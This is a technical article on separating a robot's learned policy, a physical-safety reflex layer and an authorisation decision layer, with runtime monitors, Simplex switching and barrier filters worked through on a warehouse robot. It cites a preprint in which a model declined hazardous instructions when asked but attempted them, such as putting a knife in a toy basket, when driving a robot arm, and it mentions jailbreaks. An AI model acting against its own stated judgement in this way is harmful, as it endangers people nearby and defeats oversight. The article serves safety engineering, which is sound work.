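# Learned Policy, Reflex Layer and Decision Layer: Separating Control, Physical Safety and Authorisation in Robots and Agents

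## What the three layers are and where the division comes from

In some robots, three separate parts share control of the body. A learned policy, which is a trained neural network, proposes movements. A reflex layer, which engineers build from conventional control theory, checks each proposed movement against physical limits and slows, alters or replaces it if necessary. A decision layer determines whether the robot may carry out the action. The division matters most where the learned policy changes often, because an operator who replaces the network would like to keep the other two parts, and whatever assurance they gave, unchanged. The division comes mainly from the mobile robotics of the 1980s and 1990s.

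### One robot and one command

The warehouse robot in this invented example is a low vehicle with a lifting fork. A dispatcher types an instruction to fetch pallet 14 from bay C and bring it to the loading dock. A few seconds later, the robot is travelling down an aisle at 1.2 m/s.

The learned policy receives camera images, wheel-speed readings and the dispatcher's one-sentence instruction. It returns a sequence of wheel speeds and fork heights for perhaps the next second. These determine which way the robot goes round a parked trolley, how fast it moves and at what angle it meets the pallet.

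The reflex layer receives those wheel speeds one at a time, together with the robot's measured speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Suppose the robot takes 0.25 s to respond to a stop command and then brakes at 1.2 m/s². From 1.2 m/s, it rolls 0.3 m before the brakes act and another 0.6 m while braking (speed squared divided by twice the deceleration), so it needs 0.9 m of clear floor. While the aisle ahead is empty, the reflex layer passes the policy's command through unchanged. As the gap to a stationary trolley closes towards 0.9 m, the layer starts to reduce the speed, and at 0.3 m it limits the robot to 0.6 m/s. It does this without needing any information about pallets or dispatchers.

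The decision layer works on a description of the action, such as "lift pallet 14 in bay C now, at this dispatcher's request", instead of wheel speeds. It compares that description with the site's rules and records, then permits the action, permits a changed version, refuses it, or refers it to a person. Suppose the quality inspectors have placed pallet 14 on hold. Lifting it would break no physical limit, because the aisle is clear and the load is within the fork's rating, so the only reason not to lift it is the hold in the inspectors' record. An authorised action can also be physically unsafe, as when the inspectors have released the pallet and the dispatcher has every right to it, but the robot takes a blind corner far too fast.

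| Layer | Receives | Returns | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Camera images, wheel speeds, the instruction | Proposed wheel speeds and fork heights | How should the robot move? |
| Reflex layer | The proposed command, measured speed, distance to obstacles | The same command, a milder one, or a stop | Is this motion physically safe? |
| Decision layer | A description of the action, who requested it, the rules in force | Permission, a changed version, a refusal or a referral | May the robot do this? |

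The robot should move only when the decision layer has granted the action and the reflex layer has passed the command. This works only if there is no other path to the motors, a requirement known in computer security as complete mediation.

A single model can answer the first question in the table without addressing the last, even when it is able to answer both. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), an October preprint, describes 15 trials in which a model drove a low-cost robot arm under hazardous instructions, one of them to put a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the hazardous action in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The other eleven attempts failed because the arm handled the objects badly, and the model cited that problem, never the danger, when it gave up. Yet when the experimenters asked the same model before the first motion, with the same camera frames,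 it declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones. Fifteen trials are few, and the preprint's interval for the refusal rate runs from 80% to 100%. Still, the model could evidently judge the instructions correctly, but the ordinary control loop did not require it to. A designer who wants that judgement has to ask for it separately and connect the answer to something that can stop the arm.

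Commercial software already pairs a learned policy with a check on physical limits. PickNik's documentation page *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior* describes how its robot-programming product handles vision-language-action models (VLAs), learned policies that turn camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. The product takes the policy's output in chunks of several future actions and checks every point against the robot's joint limits and a model of its surroundings before sending it to the controller. The robot maker Humanoid justifies such a layer on the grounds that some hard constraints are difficult to guarantee reliably at the policy level. In Humanoid's *KinetIQ*, the control layer can keep both arms fixed relative to each other while the robot carries a tote, and the layer above can switch that constraint on and off as the task requires. This suits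 tote handling, but a limit meant to guard against a bad policy could not work that way, because the layer proposing the actions could turn the limit off.

### Policy, state, safe set, gate and fallback

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Security engineers use the same word for a written rule about who may do what, and several papers on the decision layer use it that way. "Learned policy" always means the network that proposes the movements.

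The *state* is the set of quantities that determine what can happen next. For the warehouse robot, these include its position, heading and speed, the load on its fork, and the positions of nearby objects. The robot can only estimate the state from its sensor readings.

The *safe set* contains the states from which the robot can still avoid every physical harm that its designers specified. At 1.2 m/s with 1.5 m of clear floor before the trolley, the robot is inside the set. At the same speed with 0.7 m of clear floor, it is outside the set before it touches anything, because braking can no longer prevent the collision, so a safety check triggered by contact would come too late.

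A *gate* is any point at which the system admits, changes or refuses a proposed action before it reaches the motors. The warehouse robot has one in its reflex layer and one in its decision layer. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft preprint, divides the work among a generator that proposes actions, a verifier that computes which proposals are admissible, and the gate. It states the central claim of such designs as "Safety attaches to the gate," meaning that a worse generator leads to more refusals and fewer finished tasks but does not make the robot less safe. The claim holds only under strict conditions, including that the verifier never certifies an action that leads to harm.

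A *fallback* is a separately verified behaviour that takes over when the system cannot admit any proposed action. The warehouse robot's fallback is to brake to a standstill and lower the fork. Fallbacks have a long history in control engineering, where the Simplex architecture used a simple trusted controller to back up a complex untrusted one.

### Subsumption and the order of precedence

Until about 1985, most researchers built mobile robots on a sense-plan-act pattern, as Gat recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). Sensor data went into a model of the world, a planner searched the model for a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. The world could change while the robot was planning. If a step had an unexpected outcome, the robot also went on to execute the rest of its plan in the wrong place.

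Rodney Brooks at MIT instead divided control by competence. In his subsumption architecture, described in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), each layer adds a competence to a robot that already works without it. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders, level 2 explores, and so on up to level 7, which reasons about how objects behave and modifies plans accordingly. Each layer consists of small finite-state machines that pass messages to one another. The avoidance module treats each point the sonar detects as the source of a repulsive force that falls with the square of distance, then combines these forces with the desired heading to choose a direction. Brooks's team debugged level 0 thoroughly and never altered it afterwards. If a higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower layers keep running.

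The reflex layer owes a good deal to Brooks's layers, arguably including its name. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes the units of those layers as "simple reflex systems", in which a given input invariably produces a given output. Finishing the bottom layer first and then leaving it alone also lets engineers replace the parts above it.

In Brooks's scheme, a higher layer takes control by suppressing the signals of a lower one. If the warehouse robot were built that way, its pallet-fetching module could override the module that avoids the trolley. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had worked with the method and concluded that "sometimes the low level should override higher levels." Practice may have varied, since *Is there a future for AI without representation?* describes each layer of Brooks's robot Allen as running only when the layer below is not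 busy. In line with Hartley's conclusion, today's reflex layer can override any movement the learned policy proposes.

### Planners on top

Subsumption robots moved fast but were hard to extend, because a small change to a low-level behaviour could force a redesign of the whole controller. Some layered successors were far more reliable at simple errands, such as collecting styrofoam cups, but nobody could give them a new task without rewriting the program. Around 1990, three groups, led by Jonathan Connell, Erann Gat and Peter Bonasso, reached the same solution more or less independently. Gat credits James Firby's 1989 thesis with describing it first.

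Gat calls the three components the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. The controller runs tight feedback loops, such as one for following a wall. Each loop must finish its computation within a short fixed time and detect its own failures. The sequencer selects which loop to run, supplies its parameters and responds when a step goes wrong. The deliberator handles slow computation, mostly planning. Gat explains the three-way division by how each component uses memory. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores what has happened, and the deliberator stores predictions. In 1995, Hexmoor and Kortenkamp's *Issues on building software for hardware agents* reported a "surprising consensus" on three layers among the small community of researchers applying AI to robots.

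Bonasso and Kortenkamp's *An Intelligent Agent Architecture In Which to Pursue Robot Learning* gives the example of a two-armed robot that maintains a space station under supervision from the ground. The planner receives a list of sites to inspect or repair. If a fire extinguisher is faulty, the planner looks up a replacement and plans for the robot to put it in its pouch, travel to the site, attach itself and make the repair. The sequencer, which uses Firby's system of Reactive Action Packages, turns each step into a series of skills, which move the hardware. In a similar job on an antenna, the sequencer picks a free arm and tries the other if the first fails.

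Every condition in that plan concerns feasibility. The planner checks whether the item is faulty and whether the robot is at its dock, but not whether the robot *may* replace the extinguisher, presumably because the ground crew settled that by assigning the job. The same holds for the delivery robot in *Hierarchical Control*, a section of an AI textbook. Its top layer keeps a list of named places and passes the coordinates of the next one to the middle layer, with a time limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards them and turns left when a whisker sensor touches something. It reports back whether the robot arrived or ran out of time, and no layer can report that the robot should not go.

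In the older designs, the top layer planned and the bottom layer reacted, and engineers wrote both by hand. The main difference now is that the top layer authorises actions and a trained model controls the movement. The warehouse robot's route may still come from a separate planner above the learned policy, or it may come from the policy itself, but either way it is a proposal that has to pass the gates. The older layers were already merging before this change. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020) combines the reactive and planning layers into one.

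*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping permission out of the trained model altogether. Training shapes what an agent will choose, the paper argues, but an operator also has to establish what the agent can do and who authorised it. If a warehouse robot has left pallets on hold alone for six months, that record does not show that it will still do so after next week's software update. The paper is a perspective preprint, and its authors disclose that they built the system used in their examples, but the argument about track records does not depend on that system.

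### The ethical governor

The closest precursor of the decision layer comes from military robotics. In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology added an "ethical governor" to a hybrid robot architecture, which combined planning with reactive behaviours. The name refers to the governor Watt fitted to the steam engine to keep it within bounds. Arkin's governor sits between the robot's behavioural controller and its actuators and examines any lethal action the controller proposes.

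The governor checks each action in a fixed order. It first turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as that a target is near a cultural landmark. It then tests the action against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and suppresses the action if it violates any of them. At least one rule must also positively require the use of force, so the default is to hold fire. A further step chooses the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage. When the governor suppresses an action, it reports the reason to the planner and the operator, who can then look for another course of action.

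Much of this also applies to the pallet on hold, including refusing by default and reporting back to whoever made the proposal. Arkin's group tested a prototype in simulation and assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, which is a large assumption for any permission check that depends on perception. The governor also covered only lethal actions. Arkin told Robohub in an interview that he believed the same framework could work for personal care robots, and mentioned an "intervening Ethical Governor" his group had developed for health care.

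### What others call the decision layer

"Deliberation kernel", one name for the decision layer, is not an established term. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (2022) summarises a survey by Ingrand and Ghallab that lists six deliberation functions for robots: planning, acting, monitoring, observing, goal-reasoning and learning. Authorisation is not among them, so a roboticist will probably expect a "deliberation kernel" to be a planner. "Decision layer" is plainer but can mislead in the same way. In *Bridging Intelligence and Instinct* (2023), the Decision Layer is the robot's planning "brain", and an Instinct Layer beneath it checks every command against safety rules.

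Other names come from computer security and from work on language-model agents. *Governable Individuals* has a "runtime reference monitor" that enforces a "boundary contract". In an earlier preprint, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues place a "Runtime Governance Layer" at the "execution boundary", where its Policy Guard can allow, modify, deny or escalate a request. They relate this layer to the "robot constitution" of AutoRT, which uses a language model to filter out unsafe task proposals, and the "guardrail" of RoboGuard, which screens a robot's plans. AutoRT and RoboGuard filter before execution starts, while the Runtime Governance Layer also monitors the action under way and can interrupt it or hand control to a person.

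## The learned policy: what it outputs and why it cannot vouch for itself

Each of these gates acts on a proposal from the learned policy. In a current VLA, the proposal is a short list of numbers for the motors. It includes no estimate of how safe the movement is, and the usual ways of getting a confidence score from the network don't measure safety either.

### From camera images to an action chunk

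*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence runs on several kinds of robot arm. The model has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It receives a text prompt, the robot's joint positions, and images from up to four cameras, plus up to six earlier frames from each camera. In one example, the prompt gives the task as "peel vegetables" and the current subtask as "pick up the peeler".

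A vision encoder turns the images into lists of numbers. A backbone of about 4 billion parameters, which began as a general vision-language model, combines these with the text and joint positions into an internal representation. Nothing in that representation has to correspond to a quantity an engineer could check, such as the distance to the nearest person. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action head, turns this representation into an *action chunk*, a sequence of 50 future actions. On most of the company's robots, which execute 50 actions a second, a chunk covers one second. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 actions and then switches to a new chunk based on newer images.

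Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, explain why robots predict more than they execute. A long chunk gives a coherent movement, while executing only the start of it lets the robot correct itself. (The preprint's title refers to a store of past actions, not to a reflex layer.)

Many action heads work by flow matching, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) sets out the training step. Take a chunk *A* from a recorded demonstration and a chunk *ε* of random noise. For some number *τ* between 0 and 1, mix the two:

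*A*^*τ* = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*

The network receives the mixture and predicts *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction. In operation, the action head starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction, in four steps in ScaleVLA and five in π0.7, to produce a usable chunk.

The noise lets the policy choose between different good movements. If half the demonstrators passed a parked trolley on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would steer straight into it. Flow matching can return one route or the other. The noise also means the same images and instruction can produce different movements, so one good test run does not show what the policy will do next time in the same place.

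The loss measures only resemblance to the demonstrations. Collisions, contact forces and people's positions affect it only through what the demonstrators happened to do.

A chunk can also become outdated while the robot is executing it. *CLIFT* (2026), a preprint on fine-tuning a Google DeepMind VLA for the Unitree G1 humanoid, uses chunks of 1.6 seconds and runs each one to the end before predicting another. If the warehouse robot worked this way, it would travel 1.9 m at 1.2 m/s on a single set of images. Checking a whole chunk in advance, as PickNik's software does, covers only the obstacles known at that moment. To account for someone who steps into the aisle half a second later, the robot needs to check each command against current measurements.

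The commands may not come from the network that the operator tested. To save computing time, Lin and colleagues store chunks from past successful runs. When a similar situation recurs, their software blends stored chunks and adjusts the result, without running the backbone or the action head. On a small physical arm, the store supplied 79.3% of decisions. Tests of the original network would provide little evidence about these blended commands, but a gate placed after the software would check them like any others.

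### A slow model that plans

Several developers use a larger, slower model to direct the one that moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a reasoning model, the "orchestrator", that calls a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a tool. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator looks up the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, selects suitable clothes, and sends the VLA instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA divides each instruction into movements lasting a few seconds. When the orchestrator judges that a step has succeeded, it sends the next instruction.

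Here a trained model does the work of the deliberator and sequencer in Gat's scheme. For the warehouse robot, an orchestrator would divide the dispatcher's request into driving to bay C, aligning the fork, lifting pallet 14 and driving to the dock. Nothing would prompt it to check for the inspectors' hold unless someone had connected it to their records. According to the Google DeepMind report, the company's system reasons explicitly about safety violations, so such a planner may decline a step. But a refusal is also an output of a trained model, so the next version may respond differently, and a step is not authorised just because the model issues it.

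The planner's progress estimates may be precise enough for moving on to the next subtask, but they are also too coarse for physical safety. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind's later reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, placed a task's progress in the right one of five bands 57.4% of the time. It found the moment to stop or finish an action 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 s. In 0.96 s, the warehouse robot covers 1.15 m at full speed, more than the 0.9 m it needs for a complete stop.

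*Introducing Helix 02* describes a similar pairing in Figure's humanoid robots. System 2 interprets the scene and the spoken request, and System 1 turns camera, touch and joint readings into target positions for every joint. Unlike in Google DeepMind's pair, System 2 passes System 1 *latents*, which are vectors of numbers whose meaning the networks learned in training. A decision layer can compare an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" with a written rule, but it cannot do that with a latent. In a design like Figure's, the decision layer would need a separate description of the intended action and some assurance that the description matched what System 1 was about to do.

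### Learned balance

A humanoid has to shift its weight as it lifts a box, and its balance changes again with each step. Engineers used to write separate controllers for walking and reaching, and the robot switched between them. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of such code with System 0, a network of 10 million parameters that sits below System 1. It receives the positions of all the joints and the motion of the body, and sends commands to the actuators a thousand times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, across more than 200,000 environments with varied conditions.

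System 0 looks like a reflex layer in its speed and position. It reacts without knowledge of the task, and it prevents a physical harm by keeping the robot from falling. Figure claims that System 0 "ensures every motion is executed smoothly, safely, and stably", and offers a set of videos as evidence. The longest shows a robot emptying and loading a dishwasher of plastic dishes in four minutes, using 61 separate actions. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rates and did not say how many attempts the footage took.

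For assurance, System 0 belongs with the learned policy because its behaviour comes from training and retraining can change it. Because System 0 acts on System 1's joint targets, a reflex layer has to check the commands that reach the actuators. If it checked only the joint targets, System 0 could still turn an acceptable target into an unacceptable movement while balancing the robot.

The same applies to *CLIFT*, where the VLA sends joint targets for the arms and hands, but only a walking velocity and a heading for the lower body. A separate learned controller converts all of these into joint commands. Even this boundary between the VLA and the controller is hard to find in Google DeepMind's newest model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* presents it as a single VLA that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips" and balances its centre of gravity as it steps, squats and bends.

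### What a confidence score measures

A flow-matching head does not readily supply a confidence score that a designer could use to slow the robot whenever the score is low. Ai and colleagues note that its training optimises an approximate lower bound on the probability of the demonstrated actions, and that this probability has no exact formula. Even the exact probability would only indicate how typical an action is of the training data.

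Another method is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, use this to decide when an agent should stop reacting and spend time planning. Each network *i* proposes an action with components *μ*ᵢⱼ, such as a speed and a turning rate. The uncertainty score in state *s* is the variance across the networks, summed over the components:

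*u*(*s*) = Σⱼ Varᵢ(*μ*ᵢⱼ)

A high score suggests a state unlike those in training. In Labiosa and Hanna's navigation and motion-planning tasks, an agent that learned to use the score reached its goals sooner than agents that always reacted or always planned. The score therefore carries useful information about competence.

The disagreement score is still a poor guide to danger. Suppose the warehouse robot has five such networks and, at a blind corner, they output speeds of 1.19, 1.20, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.21 m/s. The variance is only 0.00004, yet all five speeds are too high if a person is about to walk out from behind the shelving. The networks can all share this mistake if they learned from the same recordings, made in aisles where nobody ever stepped out. The score can also be high when there is no danger. At the parked trolley, two networks may go left and three right, although both routes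 are safe.

*Calibration* is a separate requirement. A policy is well calibrated if it succeeds on 90% of the occasions when it reports 90% confidence. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a position preprint, lists poorly calibrated uncertainty among the weaknesses of current VLAs in unfamiliar conditions. Better calibration would help a planner, but it would not produce a certificate. A perfectly calibrated robot that is 99.9% sure at every corner, and takes 1,000 corners a day, gets one wrong each day on average, and its confidence score does not show which one or whether anyone is standing there.

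### Outside the training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a policy learned and those in which it works. For example, the lighting may change, or a camera may get knocked out of position. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports results on a standard simulated benchmark, LIBERO, and on LIBERO-Plus, which adds seven categories of perturbation. The system succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on the first and 92.4% on the second, so failures rose from one in 1,000 to about one in 13. A large general model, GPT-6 Astra, directs the robot through software tools and checks the result of each stage, so the figures cannot be carried over to a plain VLA, which simply outputs chunks. They do show that even for a system that checks its own work, a near-perfect score on the standard test does little to guarantee a similar score on the perturbed one.

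A new robot body is a larger shift. Google DeepMind (2026) tested both versions of its On-Device VLA on two unfamiliar robots, varying the hours of data per task. On the SO101, the newer version's success rate rose from 6.7% with the least data to 53.3% with the most, while the older version reached only 6.7%. On the Dexmate robot, the newer version rose from 24.4% to 75.6% and the older from 13.3% to 33.3%. Switching versions therefore changes the robot's behaviour a great deal, usually improving its performance on the task.

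Success rates can vary widely between similar tasks. Innovation Post reports that in Google DeepMind's own tests of Gemini Robotics 2, a humanoid succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It picked objects from a shelf with 76.3% success and from the floor with 45.7%.

None of these figures is an accident rate. A robot can fail to grasp a bulb without harming anyone, or deliver its pallet after narrowly missing a pedestrian. Most testing is also done without the real robot. Developers ran over 90% of evaluation episodes for Gemini Robotics 1.5 in simulation, after establishing that simulated and real tests ranked models in much the same order. A correct ranking shows which model is better, but not how often either fails on real hardware.

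Training data can also override the instruction. Ai and colleagues warn that if robots always did the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on those recordings will often ignore the instruction and copy the familiar behaviour. They designed tests for this problem and report that π0.7 can follow instructions that contradict the habit. With an earlier model, or one trained on less varied data, adding "do not lift pallet 14" to the prompt may have no effect if every recording from bay C ends with the robot lifting a pallet. When authorisation is refused, the system therefore has to block the command before it reaches the motors.

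Serious accidents are the hardest case to learn from because, as Kim and colleagues point out, real-world datasets rarely contain them. Collecting more ordinary data helps only slowly. If a fleet completes 10,000 independent runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300 runs at 95% confidence, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. This calculation also assumes that future runs resemble past ones.

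Physical Intelligence trains on failures as well as successes. People label the recorded runs with a quality score from 1 to 5 and note any mistakes, such as a missed grasp or the wrong subtask. In operation, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed faster than about 85% of the recorded runs of that task. Experiments in the company's report show that these labels improve performance by steering the policy towards the better part of its training data. However, they do not restrict what the policy can output, and the model learns little about the danger of crushing someone's hand from examples of missed grasps.

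### What safety training achieves

Developers can also train for safety directly, using examples of appropriate responses, human ratings or a written set of principles. Kim and colleagues accept that this can substantially change a model's behaviour and improve what it typically does, but they object that it leaves nothing to stop the action when the model makes a mistake. Those who favour integrated designs have to answer this objection.

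Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark includes tests of whether models recognise the risk and severity of injury in text, images and video, and whether they respect the limits of a particular robot body, such as its maximum force or reach. *ARC* (2026), a preprint that proposes its own governance scheme for robots, summarises the results. When models had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the images together, every major model tested had a constraint violation rate of at least 30%. These models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all released in 2025, and newer models may well do better.

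The result shows the violations that remained after whatever training each model had received. Isolating the effect of safety training would require testing the same model before and after it. The result also concerns only judgement, which does not always determine the motor commands, as the trials with the knife and the toy basket showed.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* lists new jailbreaking techniques (prompts that get round a model's safety training) among the risks. It recommends connecting the VLA to a reasoning model that can recognise hazards from their meaning, and to safety-critical low-level controllers, specific to the robot's hardware, that prevent collisions and regulate force.

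## The reflex layer: enforcing physical limits on every command

The reflex layer consists of low-level controllers of the kind Google DeepMind recommends, and control engineers have four main techniques for building it. A Simplex system switches from the learned policy to a verified controller when the robot nears an unsafe state. A control barrier function changes each command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe. Reachability analysis computes every state the robot could reach. A predictive filter passes a command only if the robot will still have a way to get to safety afterwards. Each technique relies on a model of how the robot moves, an estimate of its current state, and assumptions about what its motors and brakes can do.

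### Room to stop

The warehouse robot is again approaching a parked trolley at 1.2 m/s. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a preprint review, works through an almost identical case and gives the clearance a robot needs as

*vτ* + *v*²/2*a* + *m*

Here *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the deceleration they produce and *m* a safety margin. From here on, the warehouse robot has the brakes from that example, which slow it at 1.6 m/s² instead of the earlier 1.2 m/s². The delay is still 0.25 s, and the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the trolley.

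The robot travels 0.3 m during the delay and 0.45 m while braking, so it has to start stopping at least 1.25 m from the trolley. If sensor error could make the distance reading 0.1 m too long, the robot has to start stopping when the reading is 1.35 m.

### Simplex: switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, has three parts. One is a capable controller that nobody has verified, here the learned policy. Another is a simple controller that engineers have verified. The third, the decision module, chooses which of them drives. (Despite its name, the module belongs to the reflex layer and has nothing to do with authorisation.)

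Before the robot runs, engineers work out the verified controller's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which it will certainly bring the system back to safe operation. The warehouse robot's verified controller brakes in a straight line, so its region contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to stop. The module then repeats the following steps in every control period, say every 0.05 s:

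1. The learned policy proposes a command.
2. The module predicts the state the robot would reach by the end of the period under that command.
3. If the predicted state lies inside the region, the module passes the command unchanged.
4. If it lies outside, the verified controller takes over immediately.

The verified controller can always recover at step 4 because, one period earlier, the module checked the state the robot is now in and found it inside the region. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* likewise counts an action as admissible only if the fallback remains feasible afterwards.

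At 1.2 m/s, the robot covers 0.06 m in one period. The module therefore lets the policy hold its speed until the gap is about 1.31 m, then applies full braking. If the policy slows down early enough, the module does not intervene.

The test for returning control to the learned controller needs to be stricter than the test for taking it away, or the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the boundary. In the preprint *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), the learned controller regains control only once the robot is well inside a smaller region around its intended path.

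Simplex requires no model of the learned policy, so it suits a network that changes every few weeks. But it needs an accurate model of the robot under the verified controller, and a state estimate good enough to determine which side of the boundary the robot is on. The brakes must also perform as assumed. If a heavy load cut the deceleration to 1.2 m/s², braking would take 0.6 m and the module would have to switch at 1.46 m. If it still switched at 1.31 m, the robot would stop 0.41 m from the trolley, 0.09 m inside the margin.

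*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. In this scheme, formal verification supplies the monitors and safety constraints, and testing helps set the thresholds at which the monitors intervene.

Some designers prefer to blend the two controllers, giving the verified one more weight as the robot nears a limit. Blending produces smoother motion than a sudden switch, but Jäger and colleagues point out that the two commands can cancel each other out. If the policy steers left round the trolley and the verified controller steers right, an even mixture drives straight at it, so a mixture can be unsafe even when each controller has been proved safe.

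### Control barrier functions

Simplex discards the whole command even when a small change would have been enough. A *control barrier function* lets the reflex layer calculate that small change. The function, *h*, assigns a number to every state: positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter then admits only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which *h* changes under the command. The second is a function that is zero at the edge and grows with *h*, most simply a constant *α* times *h*. The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge, more slowly as *h* shrinks, and not at all at the edge. With a constant *α*, *h* stays at or above *h*(0)e^(−*αt*), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there for as long as it obeys the condition.

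For the warehouse robot, let *d* be the distance to the trolley and *h* = *d* − 0.5. While the trolley stands still, the distance shrinks at the robot's own speed, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. Putting this into the condition gives a speed cap:

*v* ≤ *α*(*d* − 0.5)

With *α* = 2 per second, the cap is 0.6 m/s at a distance of 0.8 m, 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m, and zero at 0.5 m. At 0.8 m, the filter passes a 0.4 m/s command from the policy unchanged and reduces a 1.2 m/s command to 0.6 m/s.

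Most robots have several commands to adjust together. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in every control period:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₙ‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + *αh*(*x*) ≥ 0

In this formula, *u*ₙ is the command from the policy, *u* is the command sent to the motors, and *x* is the state. The term *f*(*x*) describes how the state changes without any command, and *g*(*x*)*u* adds the effect of the command. Their sum is the robot model, and its product with the gradient ∇*h* is d*h*/d*t*. Once the filter has measured the state, everything in the constraint except *u* is a fixed number, so the constraint sets a flat boundary in the space of possible commands. The filter picks the permitted command closest to *u*ₙ. This problem is a *quadratic program*, and a processor can usually solve a small one within a few milliseconds.

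Suppose the warehouse robot could also slide sideways, and the policy proposes 1.2 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s to the left. At 0.8 m from the trolley, the nearest admissible command is 0.6 m/s forward and still 0.3 m/s to the left. The robot slows but continues around the trolley, whereas the Simplex controller would have stopped it.

The program is harder to solve if, in the robot model, a command's effect is not proportional to its size. Jäger and colleagues note that engineers then struggle to guarantee an answer within a fixed time. The program may have no solution, for example when two constraints conflict or the motors are too weak to satisfy one. These filters can also switch rapidly near the edge.

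### Choosing α to suit the brakes

A moving robot can slow to the commanded speed cap only as quickly as its brakes allow. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.2 m/s when it is 0.8 m from the trolley. The filter with *α* = 2 immediately sets the cap at 0.6 m/s, but this is too late to keep the robot out of the margin, which begins 0.3 m ahead. The robot needs 0.45 m to stop, so even with full braking it comes to rest 0.35 m from the trolley.

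A suitable *α* prevents this by making the filter start earlier. While the robot follows the cap exactly, *v* = *α*(*d* − 0.5). As the distance shrinks at speed *v*, the cap falls at a rate of *αv*, which is the deceleration the brakes have to deliver. The demand is greatest at the start, when the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s. The brakes can provide 1.6 m/s², so

*α* × 1.2 ≤ 1.6, and *α* ≤ 1.33 per second

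With *α* = 2, the filter would require a deceleration of 2.4 m/s², 50% more than the brakes can provide. With *α* = 1.33, it starts to slow the robot at 1.4 m instead of 1.1 m, and the brakes can slow the robot as fast as the cap falls.

This calculation assumes that the brakes respond at once. With a delay of 0.25 s, the robot travels another 0.3 m at full speed after the filter first reacts. A filter with *α* = 2 reacts at 1.1 m, so the brakes start to act at 0.8 m with the robot still moving at 1.2 m/s, which is the failure described above. With *α* = 1.33, the brakes start to act at 1.1 m. The robot then has 0.6 m and needs 0.45 m, so it can still stop in time. But at 1.1 m it is moving at 1.2 m/s, above the cap of 0.8 m/s, so it violates the barrier condition and the proof no longer applies.

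A simple correction is to calculate the cap for where the robot will be when the command takes effect. The filter then has to react 0.3 m earlier, at 1.7 m. Keeping the original formula and lowering *α* to 1.0 per second gives the same result, since 1.0 × (1.7 − 0.5) = 1.2 m/s. This slows the robot. At 0.8 m from the trolley, the cap is 0.3 m/s, half of what *α* = 2 allowed.

A better barrier function avoids some of this cost by including the braking distance:

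*h* = *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/2*a*

Now *h* is zero when the robot has just enough room to stop, and the command is an acceleration instead of a speed. Full braking reduces the remaining distance and the braking distance at the same rate, so *h* stays constant. This means an admissible command exists at every point of the safe set, and the brakes no longer set an upper limit on *α*. Ignoring the delay again, *α* = 10 would let the robot hold 1.2 m/s until it was 1.07 m away. However, the safety check now depends on *a*, so the filter will overestimate the available room on a slippery floor.

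Finding such a function is easy for a vehicle moving along a line. According to Jäger and colleagues, constructing a valid one for a nonlinear system with limited motors remains an open problem, and some researchers now try to learn the function from data. That would add a trained component to the reflex layer, and the component would need its own verification.

### A barrier filter around a VLA

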